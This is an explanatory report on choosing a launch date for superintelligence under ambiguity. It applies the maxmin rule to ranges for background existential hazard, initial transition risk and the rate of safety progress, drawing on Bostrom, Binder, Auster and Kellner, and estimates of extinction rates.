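# Setting the ranges for background hazard, alignment progress and future value in worst-case timing decisions

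## The timing problem and what an ambiguity set is

The timing problem for a dangerous technology is when to launch it, given that an early launch carries a high risk of disaster and a late one prolongs other dangers that the technology would remove. The leading example is superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. A planner could launch it now, with immature safety methods, or wait for better ones. A planner who knew how fast the methods were improving and how dangerous the wait was could calculate the best date, but nobody knows either figure with much precision. One response, from economics and statistics, is for planners to list all the values they are unwilling to rule out and then pick the date with the best worst case across them. Such a collection of values, or of probability distributions over them, is called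 an ambiguity set, and the chosen date depends heavily on what the set includes.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares choosing when to develop superintelligence to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient may live for some months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up. An operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but gives the patient many more years if it succeeds. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the risk from the disease continues in the meantime. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which one can safely decline to play, because he thinks going without superintelligence has hazards of its own.

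The comparison treats the launch as a single event T years from now, which makes the arithmetic tractable. In this report, "transition" means that event. Bostrom acknowledges that the real process may be gradual, with many small deployments, but expects the main considerations to carry over.

### State risk, step risk and hazard rates

The disease and the operation stand for two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. A step risk is incurred once, in moving to a new condition. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though it notes some earlier mentions. It gives asteroid impact as an example of a state risk, because if nobody builds a means of deflection, a strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. Its clearest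 example of a step risk is AI.

A state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous condition sooner. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay, since its size does not usually depend on how long the transition takes. Delay reduces a step risk only if something useful happens in the meantime, so the case for waiting rests on the progress of safety work, just as postponing surgery helps a patient only if the surgeons are getting better.

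Whether the state risks or the step risk is larger depends a good deal on whose losses one counts. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of part of the 2014 book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. In his 2026 paper he is far more willing to launch, but he counts a different state risk, the ordinary mortality of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die each day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it. On those figures, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent.

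A planner concerned with humanity's survival cannot use that threshold. Individual deaths, however many, are not an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The relevant state risk is the background hazard δ, the yearly rate of existential catastrophe from sources that a successful transition would remove. It is presumably much lower than the ordinary death rate. It is also much harder to estimate, because there is no equivalent of a life table for civilisations.

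A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster strikes, given that it has not struck already. Suppose the rate, δ, is 0.2 percent a year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.998 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 82 percent. (Adding up the yearly risks would give a 20 percent chance of disaster and so an 80 percent chance of survival, which is slightly too low, because a disaster in year 60 can only strike a world that survived the first 59.) The continuous version, exp(−δT), gives nearly the same answer when the rate is this small. If the rate never changed, the average time to disaster would be 1/0.002, or 500 years. Bostrom gets his figure of 1,400 years from the same division, using the mortality rate of healthy people in their early twenties, around 0.07 percent a year.

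Assuming a constant rate is a convenient place to start because it represents everything that could go wrong during the wait with one number. Bostrom himself, though, expects the background risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear.

### From risk to ambiguity

So far we have treated the numbers as known. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases like this, where the chooser knows the probabilities, and "ambiguity" for cases where the chooser does not. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people refuse to replace unknown probabilities with a best guess. The title refers to the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person acts as if maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution.

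Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) retell the experiment in its simplest form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. There are two urns, each holding 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the subject learns nothing more about urn B. The subject wins $100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People commonly have no preference between red and black in either urn, but they prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B for either colour.

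No probability for urn B fits these preferences. Someone who prefers urn A for a bet on black must think black less than 50 percent likely in urn B, and preferring urn A for a bet on red implies the same about red. But the two chances have to add up to 100 percent. Looking only at the worst possible outcome does not explain the preferences either, because all four bets can pay nothing. Ellsberg says that people in such situations do not actually expect the worst, but choose as though bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates.

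Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that the subject has too little information to settle on one distribution for urn B and so considers several. Suppose the subject thinks any chance of black between 30 and 70 percent is possible. The lowest expected winnings from a bet on urn B are then $30 for either colour, while a bet on urn A has expected winnings of $50. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected value will choose urn A every time, as people do.

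The planner's position looks much more like urn B than urn A, because there is no record of many similar transitions from which to estimate a success rate. The behaviour of Ellsberg's subjects is some reason to take the alternative rule seriously, since it is orderly and people often stand by it after reflection. One can still argue that the subjects were making a mistake and that the planner should act on a single best guess.

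### The maxmin rule

A chooser following the maxmin rule calculates each option's expected value under every member of the ambiguity set, then takes the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A small timing problem with illustrative figures shows how this works.

Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. This is the initial transition risk, p0. Safety work reduces the risk at a proportional rate g per year, the progress rate, so the risk after T years is p0·exp(−gT). Let V, the value of the future after a successful transition, be 100, and let the value of catastrophe be zero. The value of the years spent waiting is small enough compared with V to leave out. An option's expected value is 100 multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and by the chance that the launch succeeds.

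The planner can launch now or wait 20 years, but cannot tell which of two models of the world is correct. In the optimistic model, δ is 0.2 percent and g is 5 percent. The chance of surviving the wait is 96.1 percent and the transition risk falls to 7.4 percent, so waiting is worth 89.0. In the pessimistic model, δ is 0.5 percent and g is 2 percent. The chance of surviving the wait is 90.5 percent and the transition risk is still 13.4 percent afterward, so waiting is worth 78.4.

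| Option | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Wait 20 years | 89.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

A maxmin planner launches now, but a planner who gave the models equal probability would value waiting at 83.7 and wait. A planner who maximises expected value would have to be about 85 percent confident in the pessimistic model before preferring to launch now.

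The rule rejects whichever option has the lowest value under the assumptions the planner admits, so it has no built-in bias towards haste. Launching now looks safe in the table only because the example treats p0 as known. If the planner also admits that p0 might be 50 percent, the lowest value of launching now falls to 50, while the lowest value of waiting is 60.2, so the maxmin planner waits.

Gilboa and Schmeidler justify this rule with a theorem. They list conditions on a person's preferences and prove that anyone who meets them ranks options as if by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. Most of the conditions are standard, such as that preferences are complete and transitive, but two are distinctive.

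One condition is uncertainty aversion: if a person finds two options equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, a bet on black from urn B and a bet on red from urn B are equally attractive, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is a hedge, because it gives an exact 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The other condition, certainty-independence, is that mixing both options with the same sure prize must not change which one the person prefers. Classical theory has a stronger condition, that mixing both with any third option must not change the preference, and this leaves no room for hedging.

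The theorem does not fix the size of the set. The set can have a single member, in which case the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations of the set. It may consist of a person's subjective distributions, recovered from that person's choices. Or it may consist of the distributions that are possible in a given statistical problem, in which case the theorem supports the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. The subjective interpretation is not much practical help in choosing a launch date, because the planner starts without settled preferences between dates from which to recover the set. The planner wants to know which date to prefer, and has to build the set from evidence before applying the rule.

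The rule's pessimism is also limited to ambiguity and does not extend to risk. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, separates the two attitudes with the example of a trip to the beach, worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot. The trip's expected value is 4.7 under one forecast, 3.3 under another, and 4 under a forecast halfway between them. Someone maximally averse to ambiguity values the trip at 3.3. But a person who fully trusts the middle forecast, and so faces no ambiguity, might also value the trip at less than 4 (3.12 in Buchak's illustration) out of risk avoidance, which means caring more about how things go if they go badly.

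The maxmin planner in the table has no such extra aversion to catastrophe. The planner weights catastrophe by its probability within each model and is cautious only about which model to believe. Buchak also describes a milder rule that gives some weight to the highest expected value as well as the lowest. With a quarter of the weight on the highest, the trip is worth 3.65. The maxmin rule is the special case with no weight on the highest.

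### Ranges of values and sets of distributions

The phrase "ambiguity set" can mean either a range of parameter values or a set of probability distributions over that range, and the two are easy to confuse. A planner might give a range for the background hazard, such as 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. A set of distributions over that range might include one that spreads its probability evenly and another that puts most of it near 0.1 percent.

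If the planner admits every distribution on the range, the difference disappears, because the worst expected value over all the distributions equals the worst value in the range. Let W(δ) be the expected value of waiting when the hazard is δ, and let m be the lowest value W takes in the range. Any distribution over the range gives an average of values of W, which cannot be below m. A distribution that puts all its probability on a hazard where W equals m gives exactly m. Likewise, adding every mixture of the two models in the table above would not change the worst case, because no average of 89.0 and 78.4 is below 78.4.

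A planner who lists distributions therefore gains something only by leaving some out. Suppose p0 stays at 20 percent, g stays at 2 percent, and δ ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. If every distribution is admissible, the lowest expected value of waiting 20 years is 78.4, which comes from certainty that the hazard is 0.5 percent, and the planner launches now. If the planner instead admits only distributions whose average hazard is at most 0.2 percent, a hazard of 0.5 percent is still possible, but no admitted distribution can treat it as certain. The lowest expected value of waiting then rises to 83.2, and the planner waits, even though the range is the same. All other ways to trim a set also require the planner to say something about how likely the values are, beyond which of them are possible.

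The planner still has to choose the bounds, and small differences in them can change the decision. In the example with every distribution admitted, lowering the top of the hazard range from 0.5 to 0.3 percent would raise the worst case for waiting to 81.6 and reverse the decision, and it is not obvious what evidence could distinguish two such small numbers. If the planner sets no upper limit on the hazard, the worst case for a 20-year wait falls towards zero, so a sufficiently remote possibility could determine the date by itself. The procedure may also assign probabilities implicitly, since a planner who excludes a hazard as too far-fetched seems to have already judged how probable it is.

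## How the ends of the ranges fix the launch date

The planner in the earlier examples could only launch now or wait 20 years. A planner who can pick any date needs a formula for the best one. Only some ends of the ranges for δ, p0 and g enter a maxmin planner's worst case, and the same formula determines which ones.

### The best date for a planner who knows the rates

Launching after T years has the expected value

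W(T) = exp(−δT) × [1 − p0·exp(−gT)] × V

This is the same calculation as in the earlier examples, written for any date. Its structure comes from *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), which Bostrom describes as a minimalist timing model.

Suppose the transition risk is p and the planner considers waiting one more year. Safety work during that year will lower the risk by about g·p, but there is also a chance δ of a catastrophe that would destroy a future that had a 1 − p chance of going well. Waiting is better as long as g·p is greater than δ·(1 − p). With p at 20 percent, g at 2 percent and δ at 0.2 percent, the first year of safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.4 percentage points and the background hazard lowers it by 0.16, so the planner waits.

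As the risk falls, the gain from another year shrinks and the cost grows slightly. The two are equal when the transition risk has fallen to δ/(g + δ), which in this example is 0.002/0.022, or 9.1 percent. That is the moment to launch. The time it takes to get there is

T* = (1/g) × ln[p0(g + δ)/δ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, T* is about 39 years. If p0 is already at or below δ/(g + δ), the best date is today. There is no need to check for a second, later peak, because once another year of waiting stops paying it never starts to pay again.

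Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if δ is below g·p0/(1 − p0). The background hazard must be less than a quarter of the progress rate when p0 is 20 percent, and less than the progress rate itself when p0 is 50 percent.

In Bostrom's summary of Binder's result, the best launch date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is correct if "safety" means the chance of a successful launch, which grows at a proportional rate of g·p/(1 − p). It does not require g to equal δ. In the example, g is ten times δ throughout, and the planner still launches in year 39.

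McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other existential risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. McAleese says that delay helps by giving people more time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), but this rule of thumb, unlike the condition above, doesn't include the rate of progress. That rate can change the decision. If p0 is 20 percent and δ is 0.4 percent, the planner should launch now if g is 1.5 percent but wait if g is 2 percent, even though the two risks are the same in both cases.

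V does not appear in the formula for T* because it multiplies the value of every launch date equally. V would matter if the years before the launch had significant value of their own, though Bostrom finds that even then the effect of a better future on the launch date levels off.

### The worst corner of a box

If the planner has only a range for each of the three rates, the simplest ambiguity set is a box, which contains every combination of values from those ranges.

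For any date after today, W falls as δ rises, because the world is less likely to survive the wait. It also falls as p0 rises, and it rises with g. Expected value is therefore lowest at the worst corner of the box, where δ and p0 are highest and g is lowest. (If the planner launches today, δ and g make no difference, and the highest p0 alone gives the lowest value.) Because the same corner is the worst case for every date, the maxmin planner can put its three values into the formula for T* and ignore the rest of the box.

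The other three ends (the lowest δ, the lowest p0 and the highest g) have no effect on the date. Suppose δ runs from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, p0 from 5 to 20 percent and g from 2 to 10 percent. The worst corner of this box gives a delay of about nine years. If the planner then decides that safety research might go extremely well, and raises the top of the range for g to 50 percent, the delay does not change. Most planners who maximise expected value would revise their date at least a little on such news.

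Research can change a maxmin date by ruling out a high hazard, a high initial risk or slow progress, but not by only showing how well things might go, however convincing it is. One may object that this is a serious defect, because the planner ignores relevant information. The reply is that a maxmin planner wants a guarantee, and the possibility of fast progress doesn't help someone who gets slow progress.

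The worst corner need not give the earliest or the latest date either. Across this box, the best delay for a planner who knew the true values could be anything from zero to about 72 years, and the best delay at the worst corner is nine years. Of the values that make up that corner, the high background hazard is a reason to launch sooner, the high initial risk is a reason to wait, and slow progress can be a reason for either.

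### How far each end moves the date

The table below varies the upper end of the range for δ, while the highest p0 stays at 20 percent and the lowest g at 2 percent. The figures are illustrative. As before, V is 100, so launching now has a worst-case value of 80 in every row.

| Highest δ per year | Best delay | Transition risk at launch | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72 years | 4.8% | 88.6 |
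| 0.2% | 39 years | 9.1% | 84.0 |
| 0.4% | 9 years | 16.7% | 80.3 |
| 0.5% | none | 20.0% | 80.0 |

A fivefold difference in the upper bound separates launching today from waiting about two generations. When δ is small compared with g, each halving of δ adds almost 35 years to the delay. The delay grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so a planner who assumed there was no background hazard would always find another year of waiting worthwhile.

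A small error in the bound can shift the launch date by years while barely changing the worst-case value. At 0.4 percent, waiting nine years raises that value only from 80.0 to 80.3, so a planner who should have used 0.4 percent but used 0.5 loses very little. Large errors matter more, and the size of the loss depends on the direction of the error. Launching now loses 8.6 points if the right bound is 0.1 percent, while waiting 72 years loses 13.5 points if the right bound is 0.5 percent, leaving a worst-case value of 66.5.

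The upper end of the range for p0 has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Once waiting is worthwhile, each doubling of p0 adds to the delay the time that safety work takes to halve the risk, which is about 35 years when g is 2 percent. With δ at 0.4 percent, raising the highest p0 from 20 to 40 percent lengthens the delay from 9 years to 44. Because p0 cannot exceed 100 percent, the delay at these rates is at most about 90 years, which is how long a planner would wait if they were certain that a launch today would end in catastrophe.

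The progress rate behaves differently. The next table holds p0 at 20 percent and δ at 0.4 percent, and varies the lowest g.

| Lowest g per year | Best delay | Transition risk at launch | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | none | 20.0% | 80.0 |
| 2% | 9 years | 16.7% | 80.3 |
| 5% | 20 years | 7.4% | 85.5 |
| 10% | 16 years | 3.8% | 90.0 |
| 50% | 6.5 years | 0.8% | 96.7 |

Faster progress never lowers the worst-case value, but it first lengthens the delay and then shortens it. The delay is longest, at just under 20 years, when the rate of progress, g, is about 4.6 percent. Below 1.6 percent, safety work is too slow to make up for the background hazard, so the planner launches immediately. At 50 percent, most of the safety work is finished within a few years.

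Bostrom reports the same pattern. With an initial risk of 50 percent, his model recommends launching immediately if safety work removes 1 percent or less of the remaining risk each year. The recommended wait is 9.4 years if it removes 10 percent, 3.9 years if it removes 50 percent and about one year if it removes 99 percent. His formula for the best date has nearly the same form as T*, with the ordinary death rate of individuals, 2.5 percent a year, in place of δ. (It also has a small correction for the deaths that would still occur after a successful launch.)

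For an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's model gives a wait of about eight months. Replacing his death rate with an existential hazard of 0.4 percent, while keeping the initial risk and the rate of progress the same, gives about 16 years. A launch date taken from a model of individual survival therefore depends on a hazard several times higher than most planners concerned with extinction would accept.

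A planner who becomes more pessimistic about safety research therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the launch date will move earlier or later. Cutting the lowest g from 10 to 5 percent lengthens the delay by about three years, but cutting it from 2 to 1.5 percent removes the delay.

In the extreme case, the planner cannot rule out that safety work achieves nothing, so the lowest g is zero. The worst-case value of waiting T years is then exp(−δT) × (1 − p0) × V, which falls as T grows, so the planner launches today for any p0 below 100 percent. If p0 is 90 percent, the planner reasons that humanity has a one in ten chance of avoiding catastrophe, that waiting will not improve it, and that every year of delay puts it at risk. The planner also launches today if g might be negative, meaning that the risk from AI might grow during the delay. McAleese mentions two developments that could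 raise this risk: war and a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could make later progress abrupt.

I doubt many people would accept that verdict at 90 percent, and the model makes the verdict look stronger than it is. The model leaves out the value of the years before the launch, so never launching is worth nothing and even a terrible gamble is better. Bostrom's model counts those years, and in it never launching is best when the initial risk is 99 percent and there is no progress. Still, if the future after a successful transition is worth vastly more than the years before it, the verdict holds unless p0 is very close to 1. For a maxmin planner, then, whether the range for g includes zero may matter more than anything else about that range.

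### When the worst case changes over time

So far we have assumed that the planner chooses a launch date today and keeps to it. But a planner who is still waiting in ten years can reconsider, and may have a different worst case in mind by then.

Economists have studied a very similar problem. Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise*, show that ambiguity can either hasten or delay action, depending on how much of it concerns the payoff from continuing and how much the payoff from stopping. Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing Decisions under Model Uncertainty*, work out what happens when the agent keeps reconsidering.

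Their agent must act before an unknown time limit. The payoff is higher the later the agent acts, but it is zero if the agent misses the limit. One of their examples is a start-up that can improve its product by waiting, at the risk that a competitor enters the market first. The agent has several models of the situation and follows the maxmin rule. As time passes without the limit arriving, the agent updates the probabilities within every model but keeps all the models. If we read "catastrophe" for the time limit and "launch" for the action, the expected payoff in each model has the same form as W(T).

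Auster and Kellner first suppose that the models differ only in the time limit. The agent then acts as soon as acting is best under one of the models, even if waiting longer is best under all the others. This is because acting immediately has the same payoff under every model, while the payoff from a short wait is lowest under the model with the highest hazard rate at that moment. If waiting is no longer best under that model, the agent acts.

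When one model has the highest hazard at every moment, this is also what the agent would have planned at the start. Constant hazard rates always meet this condition, so the planner in the first table has no reason to change the date. If hazards change over time, however, the planner may abandon the original date. Suppose p0 is 20 percent, g is 2 percent, and the planner considers two models of the background hazard. In the first, the hazard is 0.3 percent throughout. In the second, it is 0.1 percent for ten years and 0.4 percent after that. At the start, the first model is the worst case for any wait of less than 30 years, and the planner sets a date 21 years away. Ten years later, nothing unforeseen has happened, but the second model has the higher hazard from then on, and under that model further waiting is no longer worthwhile. The planner therefore launches 11 years ahead of schedule.

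In the second case, the models also disagree about the payoff from acting. The model with the lowest payoff from acting now then determines whether the planner waits a little longer, and the hazard rates matter only for breaking ties. Suppose two models give different values to launching today. The maxmin planner uses the lower value. Waiting one more day barely changes either value, so the same model still gives the lower one, and the planner waits if waiting is better under that model. The other model may have a much higher background hazard, but as long as it gives the launch a higher value, its hazard does not enter the worst case for a one-day delay.

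A series of one-day delays can add up to a very long delay. Suppose g is 2 percent in both models. In the first, p0 is 25 percent and δ is 0.1 percent, so the launch is dangerous and the wait fairly safe. In the second, p0 is 20 percent and δ is 0.4 percent. With V again at 100, Auster and Kellner's results give the following for this pair.

| Planner | Launch date | Worst-case value, seen from today |
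|---|---|---|
| Launches immediately | today | 75.0 |
| Can commit to a date | year 15 | 80.2 |
| Reconsiders without foresight | year 83 | 69.0 |
| Foresees the later delays | year 28 | 79.2 |

A planner who can commit picks year 15, where the two models give equal values. A planner who cannot commit reaches year 15 and keeps waiting, because the first of the two models still gives the lower value to launching, and it favours more waiting. This repeats until year 83, the best date under the first model. By then the world has been exposed to a hazard that may have been 0.4 percent all along. Although each decision to wait was cautious, the worst-case value of waiting this way, judged from today, is lower than that of launching immediately.

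A planner who foresees this can choose to launch early. Auster and Kellner find the date by working backwards. They start from the date when the planner would finally launch, and look for the latest earlier date when launching immediately is at least as good as waiting. They repeat the search from each date they find until there is no earlier one. In the example, this takes eight steps and ends in year 28. The planner would still rather wait a little longer in year 28, but launches because the alternative is to wait until year 45.

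The problem arises even when the models disagree only slightly about the launch, because the planner without foresight follows the model with the lowest payoff, however small the difference. The planner with foresight is much less sensitive to small differences. As the difference shrinks to zero, that planner's launch date approaches the earliest date any of the models recommends, as in the first case.

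Survival also provides little evidence about which model is right. Auster and Kellner consider an agent who drops models under which survival so far was too unlikely compared with the best-fitting model. If the models can be ranked by hazard rate, the agent drops those with the highest rates first and becomes more willing to wait. At the rates in the example, this would take a very long time. Fifty years of survival are 86 percent as likely under a hazard of 0.4 percent as under one of 0.1 percent, and the ratio takes about 230 years to fall to one half.

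A box avoids these reversals, at least when the hazard rates are constant. If the planner admits every combination of a p0 between 20 and 25 percent and a δ between 0.1 and 0.4 percent, those include a p0 of 25 percent with a δ of 0.4 percent. That corner has the lowest payoff from launching and the highest hazard at every moment, so it determines the decision now and in every later year. The planner sets a date about 20 years away and has no reason to change it. But the planner then has to plan for a combination that neither of the two original models contained. Whether to admit such combinations is a separate decision from how wide to make each range.

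## Choosing the range for the background hazard

Only the top of the range for δ affects a maxmin planner's launch date, so the planner needs evidence about how high the hazard could be. That evidence comes from how long humanity has survived and from the opinions of people who have thought about what might end it.

### Which hazards count

A hazard counts against waiting only to the extent that a successful transition would reduce it. Suppose a nearby star might explode and even superintelligence could do nothing about it. The chance of escaping the explosion over the next 10,000 years is the same whether the launch comes in year 5 or year 50. The risk therefore lowers the value of every launch date in the same proportion and drops out of the comparison, as V did. If the transition would halve some other hazard, half of that hazard counts.

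Ordinary mortality, the hazard in Bostrom's model, is easy to measure because tens of millions of people die each year, so its range would be very narrow. The main uncertainty is whether today's rate will last. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent without advanced AI. They would then be no more likely to die during a 50-year wait than during a wait of less than ten years at today's rates.

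He leaves the impersonal version of the problem, which also counts future generations, for later work. The hazard in that version is existential catastrophe, which has never happened and so has no observed frequency.

The planner also has to decide how much of the background hazard a successful transition would remove. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further existential risks. If so, the risks from asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics all count in full toward δ. Bostrom says more cautiously that it could remove or reduce many existential risks. Catastrophe caused by the launch itself must stay out of δ because p0 already covers it, and a planner who takes δ from an estimate of total existential risk will count it twice. Harm from weaker AI systems during the wait belongs in δ if a successful transition would end that danger.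 For example, Bostrom worries that systems just short of general intelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons.

### What the survival record can rule out

If the hazard is a constant μ per year, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is exp(−μn). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives μ = 2.996/n. At any higher rate, n years without a catastrophe would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Statisticians round the figure to 3/n, known as the rule of three, and use it as a 95 percent upper bound. By the same rule, a hospital that has performed 300 operations without a death has a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on its death rate. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what one believed before seeing the record.

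Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply the same formula to the age of the human species. Instead of using the 5 percent cutoff, they compare how likely humanity's survival record is under a given rate with how likely it is under a negligible rate of 1 in 100 million a year. Their modest standard excludes rates that make the record less than a tenth as likely, and their very demanding standard excludes only rates that make it less than a millionth as likely. The table adds the rule of three for comparison.

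| Record | Length in years | Bound at one tenth | Rule of three | Bound at one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from a Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The method does not require a list of natural hazards, so it covers those nobody has thought of. Other evidence fits the bounds. The typical mammal species' extinction rate, estimated from fossils, is at most about 1.8 per million years. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the loosest bound allows for extinction. But archaeologists have found that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of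 the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

If these were the only hazards, there would be no hurry. With p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, the best delay would be about 200 years at a hazard of 1 in 14,000 and about 400 years at 1 in 870,000.

The bounds apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or fallen over the period. The risk researcher Seth Baum objects that the calculation leaves out how natural threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation (reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves give the example of a government mistaking a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliating. They reply that the record still provides some evidence about such cases. For natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, modern conditions would have to have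 multiplied the danger by between 14 and 870, depending on the bound. Most of the risk would then be human-made, and the planner would need evidence about modern conditions anyway.

### Whether survivors can learn from their survival

Some researchers conclude that the historical record makes the past look safer than it was, because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a toy model, in which P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance that humans survive it. Suppose P is 50 percent per period and Q is 10 percent. Then 50 percent of possible periods have no catastrophe, 5 percent have one that people survive, and 45 percent end in extinction. Survivors will find a catastrophe in only 5 out of every 55 periods, or 9 percent, instead of the true 50 percent. In *Anthropic Shadow*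 (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude more generally that observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of any catastrophe that could have eliminated the observers.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is incomplete. Given that people have survived, the frequency they observe does point to a higher true rate. But their survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel. To check this in the toy model, suppose people have survived ten periods with one catastrophe among them. If P is 50 percent, the probability of exactly that history is about 0.1 percent. If P is 10 percent, matching the observed frequency, the probability is 3.9 percent, about 40 times higher, so the survivors should favour the rate they observed.

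The opposing intuition comes from cases like fishing with a coarse net. Someone whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If its makers designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the presence of observers after a very long time is evidence, whether or not they could have observed anything else.

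Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the worry more seriously and find that it usually makes little difference. They suppose that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If people reach that stage by chance at a constant rate, the bounds less than double, however low the rate, because a population in a very dangerous world must reach the stage early or go extinct first. If extinction typically comes within 1,000 years and the stage takes a million years on average, the few populations that reach it take only about 1,000 years, so they would not find a record 200,000 years long.

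The bias is severe only if observers cannot arise early. If the stage always takes exactly 195,000 years, the first 195,000 years of survival are uninformative and only the last 5,000 count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before the same behaviour spread through Europe. Even if they are wrong, the rule of three applied to 5,000 years gives a bound of 0.06 percent a year. At that bound the planner would still wait about 96 years, so the dispute has little effect on the launch date.

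A different argument from the position of observers gives a much higher rate. According to the doomsday argument, humanity's future is probably short, because if it were vast, people alive now would be among the very first humans, which would be a strange coincidence. The usual reply is that one is more likely to exist in a universe with many people, which offsets the effect. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) contends that this reply fails once one allows for how observers are distributed through space, and concludes that the yearly risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2 percent. If that is right, a planner should not cap the total yearly hazard below 0.2 percent, but the argument gives no upper limit. It also does not distinguish between causes of extinction, so some of that risk could come from the launch, which p0 already covers.

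### The record since 1945

The record for human-made hazards is far shorter. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without ending civilisation, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent a year. If p0 were 20 percent and safety work cut the risk by 10 percent a year, waiting would be worthwhile only when δ is below 2.5 percent. A planner who used 3.7 percent as the top of the range would therefore launch immediately even in that case.

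This is a poor reason to launch. The bound is high because the record is short, and one would also expect 81 quiet years if the hazard were practically zero. The planner can't wait for a better record either. If g is 2 percent, waiting is better only when the hazard is below 0.5 percent, and it would take 600 quiet years to bring the bound down that far. A technology that nobody has built yet has no record, so the rule sets no limit on its hazard.

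Splitting the hazard into two factors gives a somewhat better bound. The hazard is the yearly chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the probability that such a war would end humanity. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so 3.7 percent is also an upper bound on the first factor. If the second factor is one in a thousand, the bound on the hazard is 0.0037 percent, and the planner in the running example waits more than 230 years. If it is one in ten, the bound is 0.37 percent and the wait is about 12 years.

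No historical record gives the probability that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats. They cite one group of modellers who estimate that smoke from a war between Russia and the United States could cause famines killing over five billion people, and another that expects much less soot and less severe effects. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a probability of one in a thousand as an illustration. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Together, these figures would make the risk of extinction in 1962 at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' loosest bound on the risk from all natural causes.

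Survival can therefore show that natural hazards are small, but it cannot give a useful upper bound on the hazards people have created, so the planner has to rely on somebody's judgment for those.

### Estimates from experts and forecasters

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, with unaligned AI contributing 1 in 10. McAleese lists Ord's estimates for the other risks. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks are each about 1 in 30, and other human-made risks are 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are each about 1 in 1,000, while natural pandemics and all other natural risks are each about 1 in 10,000.

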